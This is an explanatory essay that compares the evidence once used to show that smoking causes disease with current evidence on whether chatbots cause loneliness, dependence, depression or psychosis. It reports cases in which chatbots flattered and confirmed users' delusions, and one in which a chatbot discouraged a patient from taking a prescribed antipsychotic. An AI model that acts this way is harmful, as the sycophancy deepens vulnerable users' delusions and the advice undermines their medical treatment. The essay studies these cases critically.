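# How Smoking Was Shown to Cause Disease, and Whether the Same Kinds of Evidence Could Show That Chatbots Cause Psychological Harm

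## What it means to establish that a product causes harm

Between 1950 and 1964, medical researchers established that cigarettes cause lung cancer, although nobody had run a trial that assigned people to smoke. Cigarettes were a minor product until factories began to roll them by machine. Around 1900, Americans smoked fewer than 50 a head each year. Among people aged 15 and over, the figure was 1,365 by 1930 and peaked at 3,986 in 1961. Lung cancer rates rose steeply after smoking did, but car exhaust and much else had increased too, and *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014) recounts that the British epidemiologist Richard Doll at first suspected the tar on the roads. In 1950, five research teams reported a strong link between smoking and lung cancer, and from 1954 onward, studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time found the same link. On January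 11, 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, released an advisory committee's report that called smoking a cause of lung cancer in men. The committee had reviewed more than 7,000 articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*.

People now also ask whether talking to a chatbot for months or years could damage a person's mental health. Chatbots here are conversational AI systems, from general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to companionship apps. The question arises partly because so many people use them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of psychotherapy patients at a German hospital, collects survey estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people turn to chatbots for help with their mental health, though some surveys covered the general population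 and others only people who already used chatbots.

Lawsuits have also drawn attention to the question. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI and that Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, has settled. In October 2026, psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups met for what *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes as the first annual conference on AI and human psychology. The meeting, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, produced a shared agenda for research and policy, according to *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026). These events explain the interest in whether chatbots cause harm, but they are not evidence that chatbots do, since a lawsuit only alleges harm and a settlement ends the dispute without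 deciding who was right.

### The suspected harms

Researchers studied smoking's link to each disease separately and reached different conclusions for different diseases. The suspected harms of chatbots also need to be studied separately, because good evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

Loneliness and withdrawal from other people would be harms that build up over months or years, as time with a chatbot replaced time with friends. Studies of whether this happens have had mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites some that link heavy use of companion apps to more loneliness and less human contact, others in which chatbots made people less lonely, and at least one that found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health.

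Emotional dependence is a strong need for a chatbot's company, with distress when it is unavailable. It too would develop slowly. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, Banks and colleagues interviewed 58 of its users, who likened the loss to the death of a loved one. That study is among the 119 papers covered by *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026). (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots.) The review deliberately left out work on benefits, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It also found that many questionnaires on dependence simply adapt scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and that nobody has checked the results against clinical assessments. A poor questionnaire will wrongly count an attachment that does the user good as an illness.

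Depression also develops slowly, and a chatbot could make it better or worse. Bengio and colleagues report that specialist chatbots designed for mental health care can bring small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression. That finding does not apply to a general assistant that someone confides in every night for a year with no clinician involved.

Delusions and suicidal behavior are the acute harms, which can reach a crisis within days. "AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive label, not a medical diagnosis, for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The main suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, which could confirm a belief that a friend would have questioned. Diel and colleagues found only seven papers on the subject, none of which involved patients. Six were theoretical, and in the seventh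 Yeung and colleagues tested chatbots on scripted conversations with simulated users. Research on suicide also relies on scripted queries. Chatbots typically reply with adequate safety information, but some answers are inconsistent, incomplete or potentially harmful, and no one has measured how such answers affect the people who read them.

Slow and acute harms overlap a little. Months of lost sleep and isolation may contribute to psychosis, and a suicide may follow a long depression. But the two kinds of harm leave very different evidence. An acute harm happens on a particular date and often leaves a transcript or a hospital record, while a slow one might amount to a slightly higher average score on a depression questionnaire across millions of people, none of whom could detect it in their own lives.

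Of the harms Diel and colleagues examined, the worry that people who hand their thinking over to chatbots get worse at thinking has the strongest empirical support, including a few experiments. This harm concerns skill more than illness, and proving it would not show that chatbots cause loneliness or psychosis.

### What "cause" means, and what can pass for it

The 1964 committee held "vigorous discussions" over the word "cause" but could neither define it precisely nor find a replacement. The Surgeon General's *Introduction and Approach to Causal Inference*, the first chapter of the 2004 report on smoking, defined a cause as something that makes a person's outcome different from what it would have been without that cause, everything else being equal. The situation that did not occur is called the counterfactual. For a smoker with lung cancer, it is the same life without cigarettes, and for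 someone depressed after two years of using a chatbot, it is those two years without the chatbot. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers use other people as stand-ins, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from differences between the stand-ins and the people they represent.

A cause in this sense does not have to act alone or produce the harm every time. Smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Similarly, a chatbot would be a cause of a user's depression, even if the user had also lost a job, if the depression would have been milder or come later without the chatbot.

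Every study of cause has to define an exposure and an outcome. The exposure is the suspected cause, measured by amount, duration and kind, such as a pack of cigarettes a day for twenty years or an hour of personal conversation with a companion app each night for six months. The outcome is the illness or change that the study counts, such as a death from lung cancer or a rise in a loneliness score. Both were easier to measure for smoking, because one cigarette is much like another and a pathologist can see a tumor under a microscope. People may spend an hour with a chatbot on anything from tax advice to heartbreak.

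A *confounder* is a third factor that makes both the exposure and the outcome more likely, and so creates a link between them. Some doubters of the smoking research proposed an inherited trait that inclined people both to smoke and to develop cancer. With chatbots, a divorce could leave someone both depressed and with only ChatGPT to talk to at night. Researchers can adjust for a confounder that they know about and measure well. An unmeasured one can produce the same misleading link in every repeat study if it is present each time. The Surgeon General gives the example of hormone replacement therapy, which seemed to protect women's hearts in many observational studies. Then a large randomized trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found more cardiovascular disease among the women who received hormones. Women in the observational studies who chose the therapy may well have had healthier habits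 to begin with.

In *reverse causation*, the outcome leads to the exposure. A man might take up cigarettes to soothe a cough from an undiagnosed tumor, but cancer typically appears many years or decades after the first cigarette, so reverse causation is a poor explanation of the link between smoking and cancer. It is plausible for chatbots, since lonely people look for company. Huang and colleagues, whose work Diel and colleagues summarize, surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Earlier anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but earlier dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. One study with two rounds of questions cannot settle the question, and it tested dependence, which is narrower than use. Still, it is a reason not to conclude that chatbots cause loneliness from a one-time survey in which the heaviest users are the loneliest.

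### How large, how late, and in whom

Once a link looks causal, its size can be expressed in two ways that often give opposite impressions:

- relative risk = risk in exposed people ÷ risk in unexposed people
- excess (absolute) risk = risk in exposed people − risk in unexposed people

In the studies available in 1964, smokers' relative risk of lung cancer ranged from about 5 to 20. Their death rate from all causes was 70% higher than that of non-smokers, a relative risk of 1.7. This ratio is smaller but covers more deaths because it includes every cause.

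Some invented numbers illustrate this for chatbots. Suppose that each year 10 in 100,000 non-users and 50 in 100,000 heavy users develop psychosis. The relative risk is 5 and the excess is 40 cases. Suppose also that 5,000 in 100,000 non-users and 5,500 in 100,000 heavy users develop depression. The relative risk is only 1.1, but the excess is 500 cases, more than twelve times as many. The smaller ratio is also harder to prove, because a slight difference between users and non-users could produce it on its own, whereas only a very powerful confounder could produce a fivefold risk. If chatbots do cause slow harm, studies may have the most trouble confirming the kind that affects the most people.

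Raw counts of troubled users give neither measure. According to OpenAI's data, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues translate into roughly 490,000 people. Any group as large as ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would include many people in such a crisis. The figure is a good reason to make ChatGPT safe for them, but it can't show whether ChatGPT made them ill without the matching rate among similar people who don't use it.

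*Latency*, the time between the start of exposure and the appearance of harm, limits what even a good study can find. A five-year study of new smokers would have found very little lung cancer, and people might have concluded from it that cigarettes were safe. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so hardly anyone has used a chatbot of this kind for much more than four years. Psychological harm may well develop faster than a tumor, but nobody knows how much faster, so a study that finds no harm after four weeks can't rule out harm that appears later.

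All of this concerns *general causation*, whether an exposure can cause a harm at all. Courts and families usually want to know about *specific causation*, whether it did so in a particular person. If smokers get lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers, about nine in ten of the smokers' cases are in excess of the number expected without cigarettes, but we can't tell from the ratio which cases those are. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend before her death. Whether she would have lived without ChatGPT, or with different replies from it, is a question of specific causation. Statistics on millions of users would help answer that question but could not settle it. Her conversations, in turn, cannot show whether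 chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall.

### Four grades of evidence

For forty years the Surgeon General's reports had no fixed wording for degrees of proof. The 1971 report called smoking a "likely risk factor" for disease of the arteries in the limbs, the 1973 report called it a "major risk factor", and the 1974 report described "strong associations" between the two. Readers could not tell whether the evidence had changed or only the wording. Since 2004 the reports have given each conclusion one of four grades, which the CDC (2004), the federal public health agency, also put into everyday language.

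| Grade of evidence | In plain words | Examples from the 2004 report on smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient to infer a causal relationship | Proven to cause the disease | Lung cancer, coronary heart disease |
| Suggestive but not sufficient | May cause the disease | Liver cancer |
| Inadequate to infer the presence or absence of a causal relationship | Not enough proof either way | Ovarian cancer, asthma in adults |
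| Suggestive of no causal relationship | Probably does not cause the disease | Prostate cancer, adult brain cancer |

Each grade applies to the link between one exposure and one outcome, not to a product as a whole, and the outcome can be a benefit. In 2004 the Surgeon General judged the evidence sufficient that smoking *reduces* the risk of endometrial cancer, a cancer of the womb, in women past menopause. The same product can therefore protect against one illness and cause another. Even if chatbots were shown to relieve depression, we would still need separate evidence on whether they cause dependence.

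The third grade, "inadequate", is the easiest to misread. It means that the evidence is too sparse, poor or conflicting for anyone to tell yet whether a product causes harm. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "no clear evidence" that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue, and add that systematic studies are lacking. Their statement shows neither that chatbots are safe nor that they cause hidden harm.

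The fourth grade is a finding of probable safety. It would require studies that are large enough to detect an effect of the size people fear, measure exposure reasonably well, and follow people for longer than the harm would probably take to appear. Those studies would have to consistently find no effect. Even then the verdict would only be "suggestive", because it is extremely hard to prove that there is no causal link at all. In the case of prostate cancer, smoking did not appear to cause the disease, but there were hints in some studies that smokers were more likely to die of it.

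The grades describe the evidence but don't determine how anyone should act on it. In 1964 the committee considered smoking's role in deaths from coronary disease "not proven", but in the same passage thought it more prudent to assume the link was causal than to wait until no doubt remained. The 1964 evidence would probably have rated "suggestive" on the 2004 scale. By 2004 the evidence on coronary heart disease rated "sufficient".

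## Case reports and searches of patient records

Suspicion of a new cause of disease usually starts with a doctor who notices something odd about a few patients. By 1889 doctors worldwide had recorded only 140 cases of lung cancer, according to *Polonium and Lung Cancer*, and by 1912 a physician named Adler had proposed tobacco as a cause. The New Orleans surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey made the same connection in the late 1930s, as lung cancer patients became common. They had little evidence. Their 1939 paper was mainly about an operation to remove a whole lung, and it covered 79 cases collected from elsewhere and seven of their own. Blum (2015), in *Confronting America's Smoking Pandemic*, lists the paper among the early evidence.

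Such evidence was weak because so many men smoked. Suppose that 80% of men of the patients' age did. Seven of them picked at random would all be smokers about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), so a surgeon's seven lung cancer patients could all be smokers by chance. The surgeon needs to know how many similar men without lung cancer smoke, and a series of cancer operations doesn't include those men.

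Other clinicians drew the opposite conclusion from their own wards. *Cancer of the Lung in Relation to Tobacco* quotes a Turkish professor, Saglam, who argued that Turks had smoked almost nothing but cigarettes for fifty years, yet lung cancer had risen no faster there than in countries that preferred cigars and pipes. Ochsner could not have answered this objection from his case files, but it fails, as the same paper points out, because nobody yet knew how much cancer a given amount of tobacco produced, or after how long.

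The Nation's *For the Tobacco Industry's Backlash Against Lung Cancer Science, You're Welcome* recalls a 1953 article in which Ochsner wrote that many physicians would not admit the link between smoking and lung cancer, "probably because they themselves smoke". He may have been partly right, although a non-smoker would also have had good reason to doubt a conclusion drawn from seven patients. The surgeon Evarts Graham, a heavy smoker who later died of lung cancer, was also a skeptic. The ASCO Post's *Paving the Way for the Surgeon General's Report* describes how he nevertheless opened his files to Ernst Wynder, a medical student who had become interested in the question after the autopsy of a two-pack-a-day smoker. That one autopsy proved nothing, but it gave Wynder an idea to test, and his collaboration with Graham led to one of the 1950 studies.

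### The chatbot cases

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Chatbots and delusions* concedes that the worry was pure speculation at the time. Chatbot users and their relatives then began writing to him about their experiences. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he called for clinicians to document such cases properly, and several have now done so.

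*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without proper sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT told her that it could not replace him, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew over another sleepless night, it told her that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to her brother. She recovered within a week and went home, but the delusions returned three months later.

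The relapse came after she had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, but nearly everything else had changed as well, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

| | Before the first admission | In hospital | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Used through the night | Not recorded | Long conversations again |
| Prescribed stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted |
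| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
| Sleep | Severe loss | Sleep medication as needed | Short of sleep after air travel |

Stimulants and sleep loss can both contribute to psychosis, and stopping an antipsychotic can let it return. By the time of the relapse she was using a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues note that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They count this in favor of coincidence. But they had also read her conversations from before the first admission and concluded that the chatbot had helped to form the delusion, which a television or radio that features in someone's delusions cannot do. Both observations are consistent with the chatbot having shaped what she believed without causing her psychosis.

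In August 2026, psychiatrists in Denmark described a case with far fewer rival explanations. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently encouraged him. He was manic by the time his family took him to hospital. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. He and his psychiatrists agree that the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT.

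They may be right, but he was also under considerable strain. He had a thesis to finish, a dying relative, two parents newly diagnosed with serious illnesses, and a foot injury that kept him from exercising. Mania often first appears in young adults, so his having no history of it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it. He also kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and received the same encouragement, while his symptoms were easing. He later admitted that he had hidden some symptoms to get discharged, so it is hard to tell when he improved.

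*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on another man with no psychiatric history, this one in his thirties. He had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a single event, then slept about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his mania. There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, which could prolong an illness even if the chatbot did not cause it. The chatbot discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused it.

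*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest patient, a 13-year-old girl in London. Her parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot assured her that someone she liked also liked her and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She called it "a replacement friend" and sometimes talked to it for five hours a night. She also had a family history of mood disorder, earlier anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and a probable viral infection. She had gone a week without any sleep and had a supply of strong energy drinks. About two months later she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. That diagnosis makes it more likely that she would have become ill at some point anyway, though the lost sleep may have made the illness start sooner.

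In some cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages from online media before he started spending most evenings with a chatbot. Chatbot use can't have started his psychosis, but it could have worsened it or slowed his recovery.

*Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes a WHO scale that drug-safety specialists use for cases like these. On this scale, a drug reaction is "possible" if the timing fits but there are other explanations, and "probable" if the timing fits and there are none. By these definitions, the California, London and drug-related cases are "possible" cases of harm. The Danish man's case comes closest to "probable", but whether it qualifies depends on how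 plausible a spontaneous first episode of mania is as an alternative explanation.

Cases in the news are weaker evidence still. The psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon and colleagues examined 71 news articles about 36 people in crisis. Hudon reports in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* that the coverage referred to formal clinical or police records in only one case. Suicides made up more than half of the cases whose severity was clear, which reflects the cases newspapers choose to cover. Lawsuits add more cases, but these are chosen by people trying to win a claim.

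### Two searches of patient records

Østergaard's group at Aarhus looked for cases more systematically. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* examines the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT supplied at their request. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two of the researchers independently read every note.

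The notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm. Eleven of them had delusions that a chatbot seemed to have worsened, six had suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five had eating disorders and used chatbots to count calories. The rest included people with mania and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who repeatedly consulted a chatbot for relief. Another 32 patients used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, to understand their symptoms, talk through their problems or have company when lonely. Twenty used them for practical tasks. Nobody measured whether the 32 got better or could establish that the 38 would have been healthier without a chatbot.

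Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, but only for psychosis. They searched 578,058 records of 215,712 patients, dated from December 2022 to April 2026, for patients who had both an AI-related keyword in their notes and a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. After they read the notes and discarded chance matches, 73 patients remained. Seventeen of these had used AI for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use. The notes of the remaining 28, or 0.013% of all the patients, described chatbot use that made psychosis worse.

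Seventeen of those 28 patients (60.7%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users and eight of the 28 who had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but record-keeping could produce the same pattern. Doctors ask newly psychotic patients at length about the preceding weeks, whereas someone with schizophrenia and ten years of appointments has had far more chances to mention ordinary chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe.

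A first episode of psychosis is also not the same thing as a first mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. Since 17 were in their first psychotic episode, at least five must have been in hospital earlier for something else. Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18 it had amplified symptoms that were already there, and in six the AI had become the subject of the delusion. (One case fit no category.)

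Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its sycophancy. About 23 of the study's roughly 40 months came after the release, so we would expect about 16 cases in that period if the cases were spread evenly over the study. Growth in the number of users and greater alertness among doctors could account for some or all of the other eight.

### What doctors write down

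The Aarhus figure for harm, 38 in 54,000, is 0.07%, about five times Vanderbilt's. Most of the gap disappears if we count only delusions, because the eleven Aarhus patients with delusions are 0.02% of the total. Both hospitals' totals include patients who had never used a chatbot, and cases were counted only if a doctor wrote about them, so the percentages shouldn't be read as two estimates of the same risk.

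We can roughly estimate how much the notes miss. If only 10% of the Aarhus patients used a chatbot for anything, well below the survey estimates in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, that would be about 5,400 people. The notes mention chatbot use by 126 patients, or one in 43 of those users. The Danish student's case shows how information gets missed. He told the emergency department that some of his ideas had come out of conversations with ChatGPT, and nobody asked further. His psychiatrist read the conversations only months later, after he had seen a newspaper article about American cases and contacted the journalist. The conversations changed his final diagnosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

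Doctors probably record harmful chatbot use more often than harmless use. A psychiatrist is much more likely to write down that a patient thinks ChatGPT is sending secret messages than that it helped with a cover letter. If doctors left out chatbot use at random, the counts would be too low but the proportions would be about right. With uneven recording, the real number of harmed patients in Aarhus is probably higher than 38, while the harmed share of chatbot users is probably lower than the 30% we get by dividing 38 by 126. For the same reason, we can learn very little about the balance of harm and benefit by comparing 38 with 32.

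Staff awareness also changes over time. Notes that mention chatbots became more frequent during the Danish study, and in Aarhus University's *New research* Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff having learned to look out for chatbot use. He calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". They may well be, but the records don't show how many cases went unrecorded.

Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt figure of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for weekly users in crisis. This doesn't seem right, because OpenAI's figure is about five times as large and counts people who seem unwell in a given week, whatever the reason, while the Vanderbilt figure counts patients whose doctors linked their psychosis to a chatbot at some point in more than three years.

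### How many cases coincidence would produce

People developed psychosis long before there were chatbots. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies from many countries and arrived at 26.6 new cases a year per 100,000 people aged 18 to 64, with a margin of error from 22.0 to 31.7. Hudon puts the number of chatbot users at more than 987 million. If we round these to 25 cases and a billion users:

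expected first episodes per year = 1,000,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 250,000

That is almost 700 chatbot users a day who would become psychotic for the first time even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The calculation is crude because rates vary greatly between places and groups. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* reports 63.1 per 100,000 in southeast London around 2011, up from 49.4 about ten years earlier. Chatbots could not have caused that 28% rise. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* gives 31.2 per 100,000 in the east of England, where half of the patients first sought help before the age of 24. If chatbot users are younger than average, 250,000 may be too low.

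Most of these people would use a chatbot only casually, and no doctor would connect the two. So suppose just 1% of users talk to one for hours a day. By coincidence alone, about 2,500 of them would have a first episode each year. Many would presumably have delusions that involved the chatbot, because it took up so much of their time. Pierre and colleagues point out that people's delusions have always drawn on the culture around them and that technological themes are now common.

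The clinical reports, record searches and news stories described here cover roughly a hundred people, not all of them psychotic. Coincidence could account for many times that number of cases, but a large effect could also go unnoticed. If heavy use doubled the risk of psychosis, there would be 5,000 cases a year among those heavy users instead of 2,500, and a psychiatrist who met one or two of them could not notice the increase. The problem is worse for depression and loneliness, which are far more common than psychosis and which hardly anyone writes up as a case report.

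### When a few cases are enough

Case reports are sometimes enough to show that something caused harm. Aronson and Hauben, in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, compare this to catching a criminal in the act. The best-known example is thalidomide, a drug that many women took for morning sickness around 1960. Some of their babies were born with phocomelia, a malformation in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. The Australian obstetrician William McBride began to suspect the drug after seeing only three malformed children, according to Whonamedit, an online dictionary of medical names. In December 1961 he reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that one in five women who had taken it had babies with severe malformations (Vandenbroucke 2003, *Thalidomide*).

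Three children could be strong evidence because phocomelia is extremely rare. If it occurred in, say, one birth in 100,000, most obstetricians would never see a case, and three in one hospital would need an explanation. *Peripheral Nerve Dysfunction in Middle-Aged Subjects Born with Thalidomide Embryopathy* notes that the drug did its damage in a narrow period, between about the 20th and 36th days of pregnancy, when a single tablet could be enough. Other evidence soon supported the link. The German pediatrician Widukind Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide, and Sydney University Press reports thousands of cases in West Germany and none in East Germany. Even so, McBride did not make the connection until about four and a half years after the first child with thalidomide damage was born on Christmas Day 1956.

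Regulators often act on case reports without waiting for evidence that clear. To take a drug off the market, they only need to judge that the risk isn't worth taking. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of withdrawals between 1953 and 2013, although much less often after 2000.

Chatbot-related psychosis looks much more like lung cancer in 1939 than like phocomelia in 1961, because the exposure is extremely common and the illness has many other causes. Emotional dependence is a partial exception, because only someone who has had a companion app can grieve for losing it. A few good interviews can establish that such dependence exists, but not how common it is or whether the person would have had friends without the app.

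A single patient can also provide strong evidence if the harm disappears when the exposure stops and returns when it resumes. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, rank such a recurrence among the strongest evidence in drug safety, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. They give less weight to recovery alone, because many conditions come and go, and say that it can't be interpreted if the patient also received treatment. Doctors treated the woman in California with an antipsychotic during her recovery, and before her relapse she had stopped taking it, resumed the stimulant and missed sleep, so her case meets neither condition.

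Seeing what happens when a person stops and restarts would not have helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, since a tumor doesn't vanish when the smoker quits. Loneliness and dependence might respond within weeks, so a person who gave up a chatbot and later went back to it could in principle notice a difference. But people rarely stop or restart for no reason. Someone may delete a companion app because they have met a new partner and download it again after the breakup, and any change in their loneliness could then be due to the relationship rather than the app.

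## Population trends and surveys of users

Unlike case reports, which depend on who happens to see a doctor, death certificates cover a whole country. By the middle of the twentieth century, they recorded a sharp rise in lung cancer. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported in their 1950 paper on smoking that annual deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Among American men, the age-adjusted death rate climbed from about 5 per 100,000 in 1930 to about 90 in 1990, and then fell. This rise and fall followed that of cigarette consumption, which had peaked almost thirty years earlier, in the early 1960s.

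American men took up cigarettes in large numbers around the First World War. Women mostly started later, and their lung cancer death rate was still below 10 per 100,000 in the early 1960s. It then rose steeply, passed the breast cancer death rate in 1987 and peaked around 2000. This delay counts against Doll's early theory about tar on the roads, because women had been breathing the same street air as men. It doesn't rule out workplace dust, because men breathed far more of it.

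Critics attributed the increase to doctors getting better at finding the disease. With chest X-rays and bronchoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the airways through a tube, doctors found tumors in patients whose deaths would once have been recorded as tuberculosis or pneumonia. Better diagnosis surely explains part of the increase. But doctors used the same X-ray machines on women, and the rate among men rose much faster. In a 1959 review, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues also cited a Copenhagen tuberculosis clinic that examined patients in virtually the same way, with routine bronchoscopy, in 1941 and 1950. Yet lung cancer among the clinic's male patients rose about as fast as in Denmark's national cancer registry.

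The rise in deaths was real, but it could not show that smokers were the ones dying. Radio sales rose over the same decades, and a national death rate does not record who smoked or who owned a radio.

### Why a trend may be invisible for chatbots

The lung cancer trend was visible because smoking was common and its effect was enormous. To see how much each of these matters, call the rate of a disease among unexposed people 1. If a share *p* of the population is exposed, and exposed people have a relative risk of *RR*, the rate in the whole population is 1 + p(RR − 1). The second part of that sum is the excess, so:

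share of cases due to the exposure = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

The chatbot figures below are purely illustrative. Nobody knows the true relative risk, which could be 1 (no effect) or lower (a benefit).

| | Share exposed | Relative risk | Share of cases due to exposure | Rise in the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 70% | 10 | 86% | 630% |
| Chatbots, a small group of heavy users | 5% | 1.5 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
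| Chatbots, a wider group of users | 27% | 1.5 | 12% | 13.5% |
| Chatbots, a small group with a large effect | 5% | 5 | 17% | 20% |

A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults online interact socially with chatbots. Whether 27% or 5% is the right number depends on what kind of use causes harm, if any does.

A 2.5% rise in depression, for example, would be hard to detect with surveys. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 and found that 26.5% had at least moderate symptoms. If chatbots had caused 2.4% of those cases, the figure without chatbots would have been about 25.9%. But the margin of error on the difference between two surveys of that size is more than 0.8 of a percentage point, so a researcher who ran the survey before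 and after chatbots arrived could easily miss the change, even though it would represent roughly 1.7 million American adults.

Rates also change for other reasons, often by much more. YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia* reports that loneliness there fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while people increasingly used chatbots in personal ways. A change in the rate is not enough reason to credit chatbots with this improvement or to blame them if loneliness rises again.

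National trends are more useful for ruling out very large effects. If heavy use multiplied the risk of depression by ten, as smoking does for lung cancer, and 5% of people were heavy users, the overall rate would rise by 45%, which would be hard to miss unless the harm takes many years to appear.

### What surveys of individuals have found

Unlike national trends, surveys record both chatbot use and mental health for each person. Most surveys about chatbots so far are cross-sectional, meaning each person answers once.

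In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 10.3% of people used AI at least once a day. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI every day scored about 1.1 points higher than people who never used it, after adjustment for age, income, education and other characteristics. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.9 points higher, so there was no sign that the heaviest users were the most depressed. Personal use was linked to higher scores, but use for work or school was not. Time spent on social media did not explain the link.

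Perlis and colleagues also found that the odds of at least moderate depression (the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't) were 1.29 times as high among daily users as among everyone else. An odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk when an illness is common, and this one corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2. Daily users made up 10.3% of people, so by the formula above, daily use would account for about 2% of all cases even if the entire link were causal.

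The link was strongest at ages 45 to 64, with an odds ratio of 1.54, and was not significant at ages 18 to 24. That is surprising because much of the public worry is about young people. But only 214 of the daily users were under 25, so the survey could have missed a modest effect in that group.

What people use a chatbot for may matter more than how often they use it. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of university students in China, found no association between overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (a standardized coefficient of 0.039, where 1 would be a perfect match). The coefficients were larger for writing assistance (0.060) and programming (0.057), although few people think these uses are more harmful than companionship. Students who need help with essays and code may simply be under more pressure.

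*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The size of the exposed group therefore varies more than fourfold depending on how researchers ask about companionship.

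People who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower well-being than other users. The gap was 0.48 in the study's units (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), almost the same as the gap between single users and other users. More intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, but this association disappeared in the analysis based on chat histories.

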